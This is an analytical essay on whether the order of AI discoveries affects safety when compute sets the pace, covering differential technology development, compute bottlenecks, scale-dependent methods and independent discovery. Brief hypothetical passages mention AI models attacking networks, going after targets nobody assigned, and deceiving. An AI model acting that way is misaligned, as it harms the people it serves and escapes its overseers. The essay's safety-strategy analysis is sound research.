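# Whether the order of AI discoveries matters for safety when compute sets the pace

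## Compute, ideas and the claim that their order is harmless

The order of AI discoveries is the sequence in which researchers find new methods and AI systems gain new abilities, regardless of how soon these happen. It matters for AI safety because some discoveries make AI systems more dangerous and others make them safer, and a protection is most useful if it exists when the danger appears. If the supply of computing power sets the pace of AI progress, finding an idea a year early may not change when powerful AI arrives, only which discovery comes first. The claim that finding the idea early is therefore harmless depends on assumptions about compute, ideas and risk, each of which is open to doubt.

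### What sets the pace

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as three drivers of progress. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithmic advances are ideas about methods that let a developer reach the same performance with less compute, and they sometimes make entirely new abilities possible. By one 2024 estimate, they reduce the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of roughly two to six each year.

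The work of researchers, which produces ideas, is a third input, and it matters more than data for the question of order. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats better algorithms as a product whose inputs include labour, experimental compute for trying out methods, and inference compute for running the AI systems that help with the research. Whether any of these becomes a bottleneck depends on how far the others can substitute for it. If labour and experimental compute are strong complements, a laboratory that doubles its staff without buying more chips gains little.

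Progress is compute-bound when the growth of compute sets its speed, so that more ideas or researchers barely change when AI reaches a given level of capability. Ideas still matter, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers must run experiments to develop and check a method. A laboratory with more good proposals than chips to test them on therefore gains little from one more proposal. Researchers disagree about how well this describes real AI research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that growing compute may account for much of the measured gain from better methods, while *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models and gets opposite answers about whether labour can replace compute.

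A capability is anything an AI system can do, whether useful, dangerous or both. A safety technique is a method that lowers the chance that an AI system causes harm. It may be a way of training a model to refuse to help with an attack, a test that a developer runs before release, or a tool for inspecting the computations inside a model. The line between safety work and capability work is blurry. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also makes it a better product, and researchers call work of this sort dual-use. (The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.)

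### Head starts and overhangs

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) contains a formal version of compute-bound progress. It measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, and it assumes that this length depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor $A$. The speed at which $A$ rises depends on two things. One is $E$, the compute that goes into experiments. The other is a term $A^{1-\beta}$, which allows for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the simplest form,

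$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E.$$

The equation leaves out researchers' labour. This is a fair approximation only if compute is the main bottleneck, and it fails if AI systems begin to improve algorithms in a runaway loop that needs no extra hardware.

A head start is the time by which a discovery comes earlier than it would have without a given piece of work. It washes out if it leaves the dates of later capabilities unchanged. The equation shows how that can happen. Suppose that $\beta = 1$, so that each unit of experimental compute adds the same amount to $A$, and that $A$ and $E$ both grow fivefold a year. If one idea doubles $A$ overnight, from 1 to 2, it puts $A$ about five months ahead of schedule. A year later $A$ is 6 instead of 5, a lead of about six weeks. After two years it is 26 instead of 25, a lead of nine days. (These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.) The lead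 shrinks because later progress comes from an ever larger volume of experiments and does not depend on the idea. With $\beta = 0$, each advance makes the next one proportionally larger, so $A$ would permanently stay at twice the level it would have had without the idea.

A lead can also end more simply, when a rival has the same idea. If the rival would have had it eight months later anyway, the head start lasts eight months. But neither route guarantees that the effects of a head start disappear completely. An impressive early system may persuade investors to buy more chips than they had planned, which makes compute grow faster and every later advance come sooner.

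The opposite case is a compute overhang, where developers already have compute that known methods do not exploit. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a method that arrives two years late will first be used in training runs twenty-five times as large. Holding an idea back therefore does not always delay the capability in the long run, and a gain that would have come in steps may come all at once.

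### What "slower" can mean

People who want AI to come more slowly may want any of three things, and compute affects them differently.

Some people may care about the order in which technologies arrive. A regulator, for example, might want software that detects requests for dangerous DNA to exist before cheap DNA printers do. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the printers arrive in five years or fifty, as long as the screening software comes first. Someone who thinks this way will try to speed up the protective technology or forecast which will arrive first.

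People may care about gradualness, meaning that capabilities grow in many small steps rather than a few large ones. Small steps give people more warning and give safety researchers more time to work on systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

Or they may just want a later date. Extra years give people time to develop laws, norms and institutions, and to do protective work that nobody has yet thought of. Delay is less targeted than putting a specific protection ahead of a specific danger, but it depends less on having identified them correctly.

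The date, gradualness and order of AI advances often change together, since a longer wait makes any given protection more likely to arrive in time. But a delay can also make progress less gradual, as when chips pile up while software ideas are held back. When compute sets the pace, new ideas barely affect when each capability level is reached. An early discovery might still change the order, and the claim that reordering is harmless covers only that effect.

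### Differential technology development

Proposals to deliberately change the order of technologies are much older than the current argument about compute. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term "differential technological development" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it, and that with some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people can influence how fast different technologies develop, and potentially their sequence. He therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he argued that defences against nanotechnology should be in place before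 many independent powers have the means of attack, and that vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before biological weapons.

Nielsen finds this too dismissive of bans. He writes that a lock is worth having even though it will not stop a determined burglar. His deeper objection concerns which technologies count as protective and which as dangerous. A missile shield looks defensive, yet many analysts thought that Ronald Reagan's proposed one would make an American first strike more likely. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counted superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth getting early because it would help against the other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now put it in that class. Anyone who wants to develop protective technologies first has to know which ones they are, and even a thoughtful person like Bostrom arguably got a major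 case wrong, or at least took a view that the field has since moved away from.

Bostrom returned to the principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument for a university seminar, discusses the principle alongside the question of whether to slow the development of machine superintelligence. By then, AI had become one of the technologies whose order of development was in question.

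Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into a proposal for governments and research funders. Their version puts relative timing at the centre: use the ways in which one technology reduces the risk of another, by affecting which comes when. Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter by one of the co-authors, supplies examples:

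- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture does this to a fossil-fuel power plant. Permissive action links, the locks that the United States began to fit to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, do it to a bomb.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. Sandberg's examples are seat belts and airbags, which do not change how a car basically works.
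- Substitute technologies give the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

Most of what AI researchers call safety techniques change how a model behaves, so they are in the same category as carbon capture and the bomb locks. A program that finds and repairs software flaws before an AI attacker can use them would instead be defensive.

The bomb locks also show why timing can matter within a single project. Governments built the weapons before the locks, military practice lagged well behind the order to fit them, and some launch codes may have been all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features often do little if engineers add them late.

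Sandbrink and colleagues say their proposal requires that someone can foresee what a technology will do and that someone can change when it arrives. They conclude that both are sometimes possible, even late in the spread of a harmful technology. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) made much the same case in a peer-reviewed journal under a new name.

### The argument in three premises

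A compute-bound world gives a reason to think that, for AI, none of this effort is needed. The full argument runs:

1. Compute fixes when AI reaches each capability level.
2. Researchers will have found the ideas needed for each level by then, whoever works on them.
3. Risk depends only on which levels AI reaches and when.

Therefore a change in the order of discoveries leaves the risk as it was.

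The argument is valid. Let $T(L)$ be the date on which AI reaches capability level $L$. By the premise about compute, each $L$ has an earliest possible date. By the premise about ideas, nothing else delays reaching $L$, so $T(L)$ is that earliest date. By the premise about risk, the dates $T(L)$ alone determine the risk. Swapping the order of two researchers' discoveries does not change any $T(L)$, so it cannot change the risk.

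It also needs all three premises. For example, if compute does not fix the dates and a good enough idea can bring a level forward by a year, an early discovery changes $T(L)$ and may raise or lower the risk.

Suppose instead that compute sets the earliest date for reaching a level of AI, but the ideas needed sometimes come later. Then whoever finds the missing idea moves the date, and if the chips were ready long before, there may be an overhang and a jump. A general belief that technologies come sooner or later doesn't help here, because the wait can be very long. *Differential technological development*, an introduction to the concept, mentions the worry that steering technology is futile because people will eventually develop whatever is feasible. Bostrom's more careful version, which Sandberg calls the technology completion conjecture, is that unless scientific and technological effort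 effectively stops, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Charles Babbage's programmable mechanical calculator shows how long that can take. He designed it in the 1820s and engineers finished most of it in 1991, though Sandberg notes that it could probably have been built with the tolerances of Babbage's own day. AI research has far more money and competition behind it than Babbage had, so its delays should be shorter, but the argument works only if they are close to zero.

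The premise about ideas is also narrower than it first seems. It covers only the ideas *needed for* a capability level. A developer can train a model that breaks into computer networks without knowing how to inspect or restrain it, and the premise doesn't imply that those techniques will be ready when the model is.

The argument relies entirely on the premise about risk to close that gap. Consider two possible histories in which AI systems learn to attack well-defended networks in the same month. In one, developers already have a reliable way to notice when a model goes after targets that nobody gave it. In the other, they find that method a year later. The premise implies that the two histories are equally safe because their capability levels and dates are identical, but few people would agree.

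A defender could reply that a safety technique is itself a sort of capability, and that compute fixes its date as well. But if compute fixes the date of every technique, dangerous and protective alike, then nobody can change the order, and the argument becomes that reordering is impossible rather than harmless. That is an empirical claim, and a much stronger one than the claim that compute limits the growth of capabilities.

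Sandberg's historical thought experiment counts against the premise about risk. He argues that vaccines could have come before long-range sea voyages and would then have prevented massive pandemics in the New World. Both histories contain the same technologies, and the ships could have sailed in the same years, so only the order differs. The case shows that order can matter a great deal, but it is a limited guide to AI. It involves a shift of centuries, whereas one AI laboratory's discovery might change the date of another's by months. Some orders are also impossible, since telescopes had to wait for clear glass, and many AI methods may depend on earlier ones in the same way.

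### A strong claim and a weak one

The three premises support a strong claim, that no change in the order of discoveries, however large, affects the risk. People who say their own work makes no difference often mean only that one researcher hardly changes the order. The weaker claim relies on replaceability, the degree to which others would have made the same discovery soon anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects a version of this argument, which holds that work that pushes capabilities matters little if others are likely to do the same or similar work shortly afterwards.

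A researcher's choice affects risk by roughly how far it shifts the order of discoveries, multiplied by how much such a shift matters. The strong claim is that the second factor is zero, whereas the weak claim is only that the first is small, which can be true even if order matters enormously.

A small change in the order of discoveries can still matter. Suppose that having a certain safety technique a year earlier would halve the chance of a catastrophe, and that the benefit builds up evenly over the year. A researcher who brings the technique forward by one week then removes about one per cent of the original danger, which most people would be glad to have done in a career. The weak claim, that a single paper shifts the order very little, may also be true of each of a thousand papers but false of all of them together.

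So if order matters, the strong claim is false, but the weak one can still be true. Evidence that rivals copy each other within months supports only the weak claim.

### Why the question is live in 2026

A researcher with a dual-use result has to decide whether to pursue it and whether to publish it. If the strong claim is right, any effect the decision has on the order of discoveries does not change the risk, and the usual reasons for doing good science can settle it. If only the weak claim is right, the decision depends on how soon others would make the same discovery and who they are. Companies face the same choice. The AI developer Anthropic has justified its existence partly by the safety methods it publishes, which rivals can adopt. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead accelerates the field.

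Calls to slow the whole field have made the question of order more pressing. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

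On the premise that risk depends only on capability levels and their dates, pacing could still make the world safer or more dangerous by changing those dates. But the benefit Amodei expects comes mainly from the order of discoveries. He hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and wants developers to spend it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If the premise were true, what they learned about alignment in that time would not affect risk.

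## Which ideas have to wait for compute

A toy model shows how ideas can still have influence even if compute fixes when AI reaches each capability level. Suppose a discovery becomes usable once someone has found the idea and enough compute exists to make it work. The numbers below are illustrative and count months from now.

If researchers find the idea for a capability in month 12, but the compute it requires won't exist until month 24, the capability becomes usable in month 24. Finding the idea in month 6 instead would not make the capability usable any sooner.

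Suppose developers will have enough compute by month 15 to test a safety technique meant to control that capability, but no one will find the idea until month 30. The technique then becomes usable six months after the capability. Finding the idea nine months earlier would make it usable in month 21, three months before the capability.

In general, if $i$ is the month of the idea and $c$ the month of the compute, the discovery becomes usable in month $\max(i, c)$. A head start of $h$ months brings that date forward by

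$$\min\bigl(h,\ \max(i-c,\,0)\bigr).$$

For the safety technique, $i-c$ is 15, so only the first fifteen months of any head start on the idea make the technique usable sooner. For the capability, the idea comes before the compute, so a head start makes no difference. Extra chips would speed up the capability here but not the safety technique. If all the compute in the example came six months sooner, the capability would be usable in month 18 and the safety technique still in month 30, which would double the gap between them from six months to twelve.

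Even if compute sets the date of a capability, an early idea can still change the order of discoveries. This requires a capability that needs more compute and a safety technique that needs only a new idea. Some safety techniques need more compute too, because researchers can't test them until stronger models exist. The toy model also assumes that an idea is useless until enough compute is available and fully useful afterwards. Real methods don't divide this cleanly, and several researchers have tried to measure how their value changes with scale.

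### Methods that gain from scale

The usual measure of an algorithmic improvement is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one's performance. If a method halves the compute needed in both small and large models, its gain is scale-invariant. If the gain grows with the amount of compute used, the method is scale-dependent and helps small models little.

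*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tries to account for an earlier estimate that training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team took a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and undid improvements to its activation functions, way of marking word order, normalisation, learning-rate schedule and optimiser, one at a time. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

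That left most of the 22,000 unexplained. The team then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. Removing four later improvements from the Transformer made it less efficient by about the same factor at every size. The gap between Transformers and LSTMs, however, widened with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy error threshold, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

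A second scale-dependent change concerned how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues published a recipe in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. The two recipes are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, and the corrected one is more efficient only in larger runs. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with early Transformers multiplied efficiency by 352, the corrected recipe by 3.7, and all the scale-invariant changes together by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

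If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress from new discoveries came from two ideas that became more useful as developers bought more compute. A head start on such an idea would have helped, but much less than its later usefulness suggests. At the compute budgets used in these experiments, the Transformer would have reduced the compute a team needed by a factor of roughly eight. By 2017, that factor was nearly ten times as large.

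Without enough compute, researchers may also be unable to tell a good idea from bad ones, even if they have it years early. Gundlach and colleagues point out that scale-dependent methods look modest in small tests, and that some might even make small models worse. Small experiments helped to mislead the whole field in the case of Kaplan's recipe. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many methods that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Ho adds that RLHF and training models to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, although people could have had both ideas by then.

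The study's estimates are less certain than the direction of the effect. Ho objects that the study extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that the relationship between a method's value and scale may be different at larger scales. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent either way, the two large ideas still accounted for most of the gain. But they concede that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap, since few people have tried to train them at scale.

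A larger limitation for the question of order is that the study measures only how much compute developers need to train a model to predict text. Gundlach and colleagues note that this leaves out methods that change what a model is useful for, such as instruction tuning and constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles. Many safety techniques are of this kind. The evidence that large gains wait for compute therefore comes mostly from capability research, and we can infer little from it about whether safety techniques wait too.

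It also leaves out experiments on training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran small-scale tests of model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and of datasets from the same years. The oldest dataset held web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest held pages chosen from a far larger collection by a program that predicts which ones will improve a model. Better data improved results more than better model recipes did, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the model work mattered much less. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so their finding fits the modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for later changes to the design.

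A developer can probably use a better data filter soon after finding it. Capabilities rose in the year before Ho's February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more convincingly than scale-dependent methods do. But he allows that improvements in data could also depend on scale.

### Ideas that pay in small models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that don't have to wait for more compute. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at low compute but helps a great deal at high compute. To test the distinction, they trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They counted how many steps each altered model needed to match the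 plain model's final error. A gain above 1 means the method saves compute.

| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classed three techniques as compute-independent: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range; rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart two words are; and FlashAttention, which arranges calculations to suit a chip's memory. They classed multi-query and sparse attention as compute-dependent. Both simplify the step in which a model relates each word to the others.

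The results roughly fit the pattern, with some problems. The methods that were supposed to work equally well at any scale lost much of their advantage when the model doubled in size. Short runs may have made them look better than they are, since full training of the larger model takes around 600,000 steps. On the reported gains, the compute-dependent methods got closer to the plain model in the larger size but never beat it. However, the published figures are hard to reconcile, because both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower error than the plain model in the larger size, which should put their gain above 1 by the study's own definition. Either way, they did better in the larger model, but two sizes this close together are weak evidence for a general law.

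Even so, ideas that bring gains early are a problem for the premise that compute fixes the dates, because they reduce the compute a capability needs. In the toy model, they make the compute date earlier. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a method that cuts the requirement by a factor of 3.48 brings the date forward by about nine months, and a factor of 1.80 brings it forward by a little over four. It is unclear whether such gains hold in models thousands of times larger, but even a factor of 1.5 would bring the date forward by about three months.

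Sanderson and colleagues also compare two real models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for a Llama model of similar or lower quality. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, and the two companies used different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one idea. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that a given capability needs a fixed amount of compute. Methods that need less compute also let actors with fewer chips reach the same capability.

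Researchers can disagree about whether an idea depends on compute even years after its discovery. DeepSeek's V3 uses a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few parts of a large model process each word. Sanderson and colleagues class this design as compute-dependent and give it a factor of seven to eleven, while Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant factor of two. Both teams took their figures from earlier literature and did not test the design themselves. Anyone predicting whether an early discovery will make a lasting difference would have to make the same judgement with less evidence.

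### Whether algorithms multiply compute or wait for it

Tom Cunningham and colleagues put the difference into two equations in an appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the standard model, capability $C$ is the product of algorithmic quality $A$ and training compute $T$:

$$C = A \cdot T.$$

Researchers rarely observe $A$ directly. They work it out as whatever part of the growth in capability compute does not explain. The alternative model is a deliberately extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as far as there is compute to exploit them:

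$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T.$$

Suppose $A$ and $T$ both start at 100, so both models give a capability of 10,000. If a discovery then doubles $A$ to 200, capability doubles at once to 20,000 in the standard model but stays at 10,000 in the alternative. When compute also reaches 200, both models give 40,000. In the alternative, the early discovery has no effect until compute catches up, and then it has its full effect, much as in the toy model.

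The choice of equation matters for the premise about compute. Under the standard equation, a discovery changes the date of every capability level above the current one, whereas under the alternative it changes none of them as long as $A$ is already ahead of $T$. Cunningham and colleagues say the work of Gundlach's team shows conclusively that the standard equation is wrong. That claim seems too strong, because the results rest on models of under 30 million parameters and a long extrapolation, but the standard equation does look too simple.

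They then suggest another explanation for the same findings, which is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because compute was growing. Nobody knows exactly which designs would lead to superintelligence given enough chips, and one reason may be that people have little incentive to look for methods they can neither use nor check. Inventors work on whatever the conditions reward, which economists call directed technical change. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic groups with few chips already do to some extent.

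This explanation weakens the premise because the past record of scale-dependent progress would reflect where people looked and wouldn't show that other kinds of ideas are rare, so a long chip shortage might slow AI less than the record suggests. But it also supports the premise, at least for head starts, because it implies that capability ideas tend to turn up around the time compute makes them worthwhile.

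Suppose a capability needs both an idea and enough compute, and both come in month 24. Finding the idea six months early wouldn't bring the capability forward, but finding it six months late would delay the capability by six months. So a researcher who argues that an early capability result is harmless because compute sets the date can't assume that holding the result back would be pointless. If others would have found the idea by month 24 anyway, neither releasing the result nor holding it back changes the date, but that conclusion depends on others finding the idea, not just on when the compute arrives.

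### Whether researchers can stand in for experiments

Even a method that works in small models can be delayed by a queue for experiments. Whether this happens depends on how well human or AI researchers can replace experiments with thought, for example by choosing tests more carefully or learning more from each one.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each they estimated research compute $K$, staff $H$, wages $w$ and the price of compute $r$, and then fitted the equation

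$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, is the percentage by which companies raise compute per employee when labour becomes one per cent more expensive relative to compute. When $\sigma$ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and at 0 research needs them in fixed proportions.

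Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between labour and raw compute, which suggests that the two are strong substitutes. When they replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by the compute of the company's main training runs, the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and experiments look like nearly perfect complements.

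The estimates differ because, relative to wages, the price of a calculation fell sharply while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies bought far more calculations per employee, which looks like substituting computing for labor. But the main training runs grew so fast that the price of an experiment close to their size rose faster than wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of spending to these experiments, as buyers do when they have no good substitute.

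So the result depends on whether researchers need experiments near the size of the best models, which cannot be determined from the data. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for the division between research and training compute, a ratio of one to three at OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The two ratios may measure different things, but they are far apart. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings on substitution inconclusive, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a model from October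 2026, still treats experimental compute as only a possible bottleneck.

The case against a hard bottleneck comes from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its publisher labels as rough. It uses a standard production formula that gives compute and researchers equal weight, with $\rho = (\sigma-1)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If compute stays fixed and the supply of researchers grows without limit, the maximum speed is $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's for any $\rho$ below zero. Economists have estimated $\sigma$ at 0.7 for American manufacturing, which makes the maximum about five times today's speed. With the near-zero elasticity of Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, the maximum would equal today's speed, so unlimited researchers would add nothing. Their first estimate implies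 no maximum.

Forethought finds it implausible that the maximum speed-up is low. Trillions of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, optimise every part of the software and find ways to learn more from small runs. It seems odd that all this would speed up progress only fivefold. Factories offer few comparable opportunities, and estimates from manufacturing come from cases in which the ratio of workers to capital varied by about a factor of two. They are a weak basis for predicting what happens when it varies by a factor of a million. Progress also needs only one route to stay open, so a bottleneck on large experiments matters less if better data or better software around a model can take their place.

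The note's most direct argument against the idea that near-frontier experiments are the scarce input is that algorithmic progress apparently didn't slow when those experiments became rarer. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI compute, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If they were the scarce input, progress should have slowed. This is a good argument, but the work of Gundlach and colleagues weakens it. If much of the measured progress came from applying a few old ideas at ever larger scale, the measure could have kept rising while the rate of new discoveries fell.

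Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Ho, who puts more weight on compute bottlenecks, puts the chance of a similar event at about 15 per cent. People on both sides of this dispute expect compute to slow research somewhat, but not to determine its pace exactly.

A shortage of experiments also affects the order of discoveries more directly than the speed of progress. If a laboratory can run only so many large tests, testing one idea sooner means testing another later, and the tighter the limit, the more the choice of tests determines the order. A researcher's extra proposal may then decide which discovery comes first without changing the overall rate of progress.

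### Which head starts survive

A head start on a capability idea is most likely to disappear if the method benefits strongly from scale and compute is still scarce. The corrected training recipe is the clearest example, since it would have provided almost no benefit at the sizes where Kaplan's team made their mistake. A head start on the Transformer would have been only partly lost. Premise 1 is most believable for ideas like these, which include some of the most important ones.

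Ideas that already work in small models take effect soon after someone finds them. Most of the measured examples give gains under a factor of two, and each of these shifts later capabilities by a few months at most. A large idea that is overdue also takes effect soon after discovery, because developers already have the compute to exploit it. In that case, finding the idea earlier brings the capability forward by up to the whole length of the delay, and premise 1 is false.

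Some safety techniques may have to wait for compute, while others may not. A better way to test a model for dangerous behaviour may need only a model that exists today and someone who thinks of the test. Discovering such a technique earlier makes it usable earlier by the same amount. A head start helps much less if the technique works only on systems that nobody can yet train, or if checking it takes large experiments that a laboratory doesn't have the compute to run.

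Compute is probably only a partial constraint, which makes the toy model's reassuring result less secure. Suppose each month of head start on the capability's idea brings the capability forward by a third of a month, instead of having no effect. If a dual-use line of research gives both the capability and the safety technique a nine-month head start, the technique still moves from month 30 to month 21, but the capability also moves from month 24 to month 21, so the technique loses its three-month lead.

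If two-thirds of the head start survives, the capability comes in month 18, three months before the technique. That gap is shorter than the original six months, so the order is less dangerous. But the capability also comes six months sooner, which leaves less time to develop other protections. Anyone deciding whether to do the research would have to weigh the shorter gap against the earlier date, unless compute binds completely.

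## Whether one group's choices can change the order

Under premise 2 of the argument that reordering is harmless, researchers will have found the ideas needed for each level of AI by the time the compute arrives, regardless of who works on them. If this is true, a laboratory that drops a line of research leaves it to someone else. How much one group can change the order of discoveries therefore depends on how long other groups would take to make them.

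### Certain to come, but in what order

The broadest reason to think that nobody's choices matter much is Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, that humanity will obtain every important basic capability unless research effectively stops. Sandberg gives a reason to believe it, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Some steps need only one actor, and well-meaning actors who judge a step independently will sometimes misjudge it. If each of 50 laboratories has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous project is worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 92 per cent. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

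The conjecture implies that every capability arrives eventually, but not when or in what order, so it is consistent with a defence arriving before the threat it counters or fifty years after. Sandberg imagines a world that developed space rockets before it discovered radioactivity. People there might have had settlements beyond Earth by the time they could build nuclear weapons, which would have made a nuclear war less likely to kill everyone. He thinks technologies could often arrive in a different order, because many develop slowly and independently of each other.

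### Simultaneous discovery

Inventions that several people made at about the same time are better evidence for premise 2. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the example of aluminium smelting. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process in 1886. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day.

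In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas documented 150 cases of people independently making the same discovery, and in 1961 Robert Merton found 261, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton added that people had been rediscovering the pattern itself since at least the early nineteenth century. The psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases, and Kelly (2010) takes his results to show that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

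Unlike the completion conjecture, this evidence is relevant to the order of discoveries. If a rival would have made the same discovery within weeks, the first inventor can change its place only relative to other discoveries due in those weeks. Suppose a group finds a safety technique eight months before others would have, and the capability it addresses is equally likely to arrive at any time in the two years after the group's discovery. The head start then determines which comes first in one case out of three. If rivals were only two weeks behind, it would do so in about one case out of fifty.

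We can't tell from the lists how typical these cases are, because the lists leave out discoveries that only one person made. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews research on the rate and concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas we know will be big, but less common for others.

That difference could matter a lot for AI. A method that halves the cost of training is valuable to every laboratory, so several are probably looking for it. There is little demand for a way to detect deception in models that nobody has built yet, and if the one group working on it gives up, it may be a long time before another takes it up. One group may therefore have more influence over when some safety techniques arrive than over when capabilities do. This is an inference from Clancy's general finding, and it is weaker for safety techniques that also improve a product,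 since companies have their own reasons to look for those.

### The case that the order is fixed

Barnett and colleagues claim much more than the record of simultaneous discovery shows. In an essay for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, they claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever anyone chooses. Each invention depends on earlier ones, nobody designed these dependencies, and inventions tend to follow soon after their prerequisites. Even civilisations without contact ended up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies, after more than ten thousand years of separate development.

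Dependencies fix only part of the order, however, because they don't rank two inventions when neither needs the other. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's reply to the essay, makes this point about computer security. Nobody can develop defences for computer networks before networks exist, but Drago sees no reason in principle why tools for attack must come before tools for defence. In practice, defenders may have to see a kind of attack before they know what to defend against, so in some cases the order is less open to choice than he suggests.

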